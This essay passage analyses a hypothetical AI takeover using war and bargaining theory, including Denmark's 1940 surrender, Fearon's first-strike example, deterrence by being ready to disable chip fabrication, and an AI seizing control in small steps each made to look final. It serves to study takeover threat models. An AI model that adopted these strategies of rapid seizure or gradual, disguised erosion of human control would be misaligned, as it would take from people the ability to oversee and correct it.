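### If a takeover took only days

Wars with mismatched strategies lasted almost five years on average, which gave the weaker side time to wear down the stronger side's political will. By contrast, Germany occupied Denmark in a few hours on 9 April 1940. The Danes' independence was at stake, but their government gave in before anyone could find out how long they would have fought. A resistance movement grew later, but the occupation lasted until Germany's defeat in 1945.

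Suppose humans have a 3 per cent chance each month of making an AI give up. Over five years, their chance of success would be 84 per cent. If the AI needed only a week to make resistance impossible, their chance would be 0.7 per cent, and doubling the monthly chance would raise it to just 1.4 per cent. An AI that expected to win this quickly could know exactly how much people cared and still not be deterred.

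Resolve could still matter if people acted on it beforehand. A nuclear war might be over in hours, but the threat of retaliation can deter one because the missiles are ready before it starts. People who cared enough about keeping control might prepare to disable the machines that make advanced chips, so that an AI would gain much less by taking over. These preparations would have to survive the AI's first move, and the AI would have to know about them without being able to stop them from working. They would deter the AI only while it needed the machines.

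Speed could also make both sides want to strike first. If the side that attacked first in Fearon's example won 80 per cent of the time, attacking would be worth $60 to each, so no division of the $100 would keep both peaceful. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains real wars. Many leaders in 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. But people and AIs have no such history, and people might be able to switch off an AI within an hour even if it could win a war in a week.

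There are good reasons to expect a slower takeover. An early AI would depend on human workers, and machines to replace them would take years to build. An AI could not rehearse taking over the whole world, so a cautious one might try each step separately. If it still needed people to work for it, even a quick seizure of power might begin a long struggle, as the fall of Baghdad did in 2003. Weaker AIs that expected to be shut down might also attempt a takeover first and fail. People would then have a chance to prepare, and later AIs would have some evidence of how humans respond.

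People might not resist even if they had more time. Suppose they value full control at 100 and would lose 20 by fighting a war. If an AI takes 2 at a time, no single step is worth fighting over, but after 50 steps they have no control left. Fighting over the first step would make sense only if they believed the others would follow, so a patient AI would try to make each step look like the final one.
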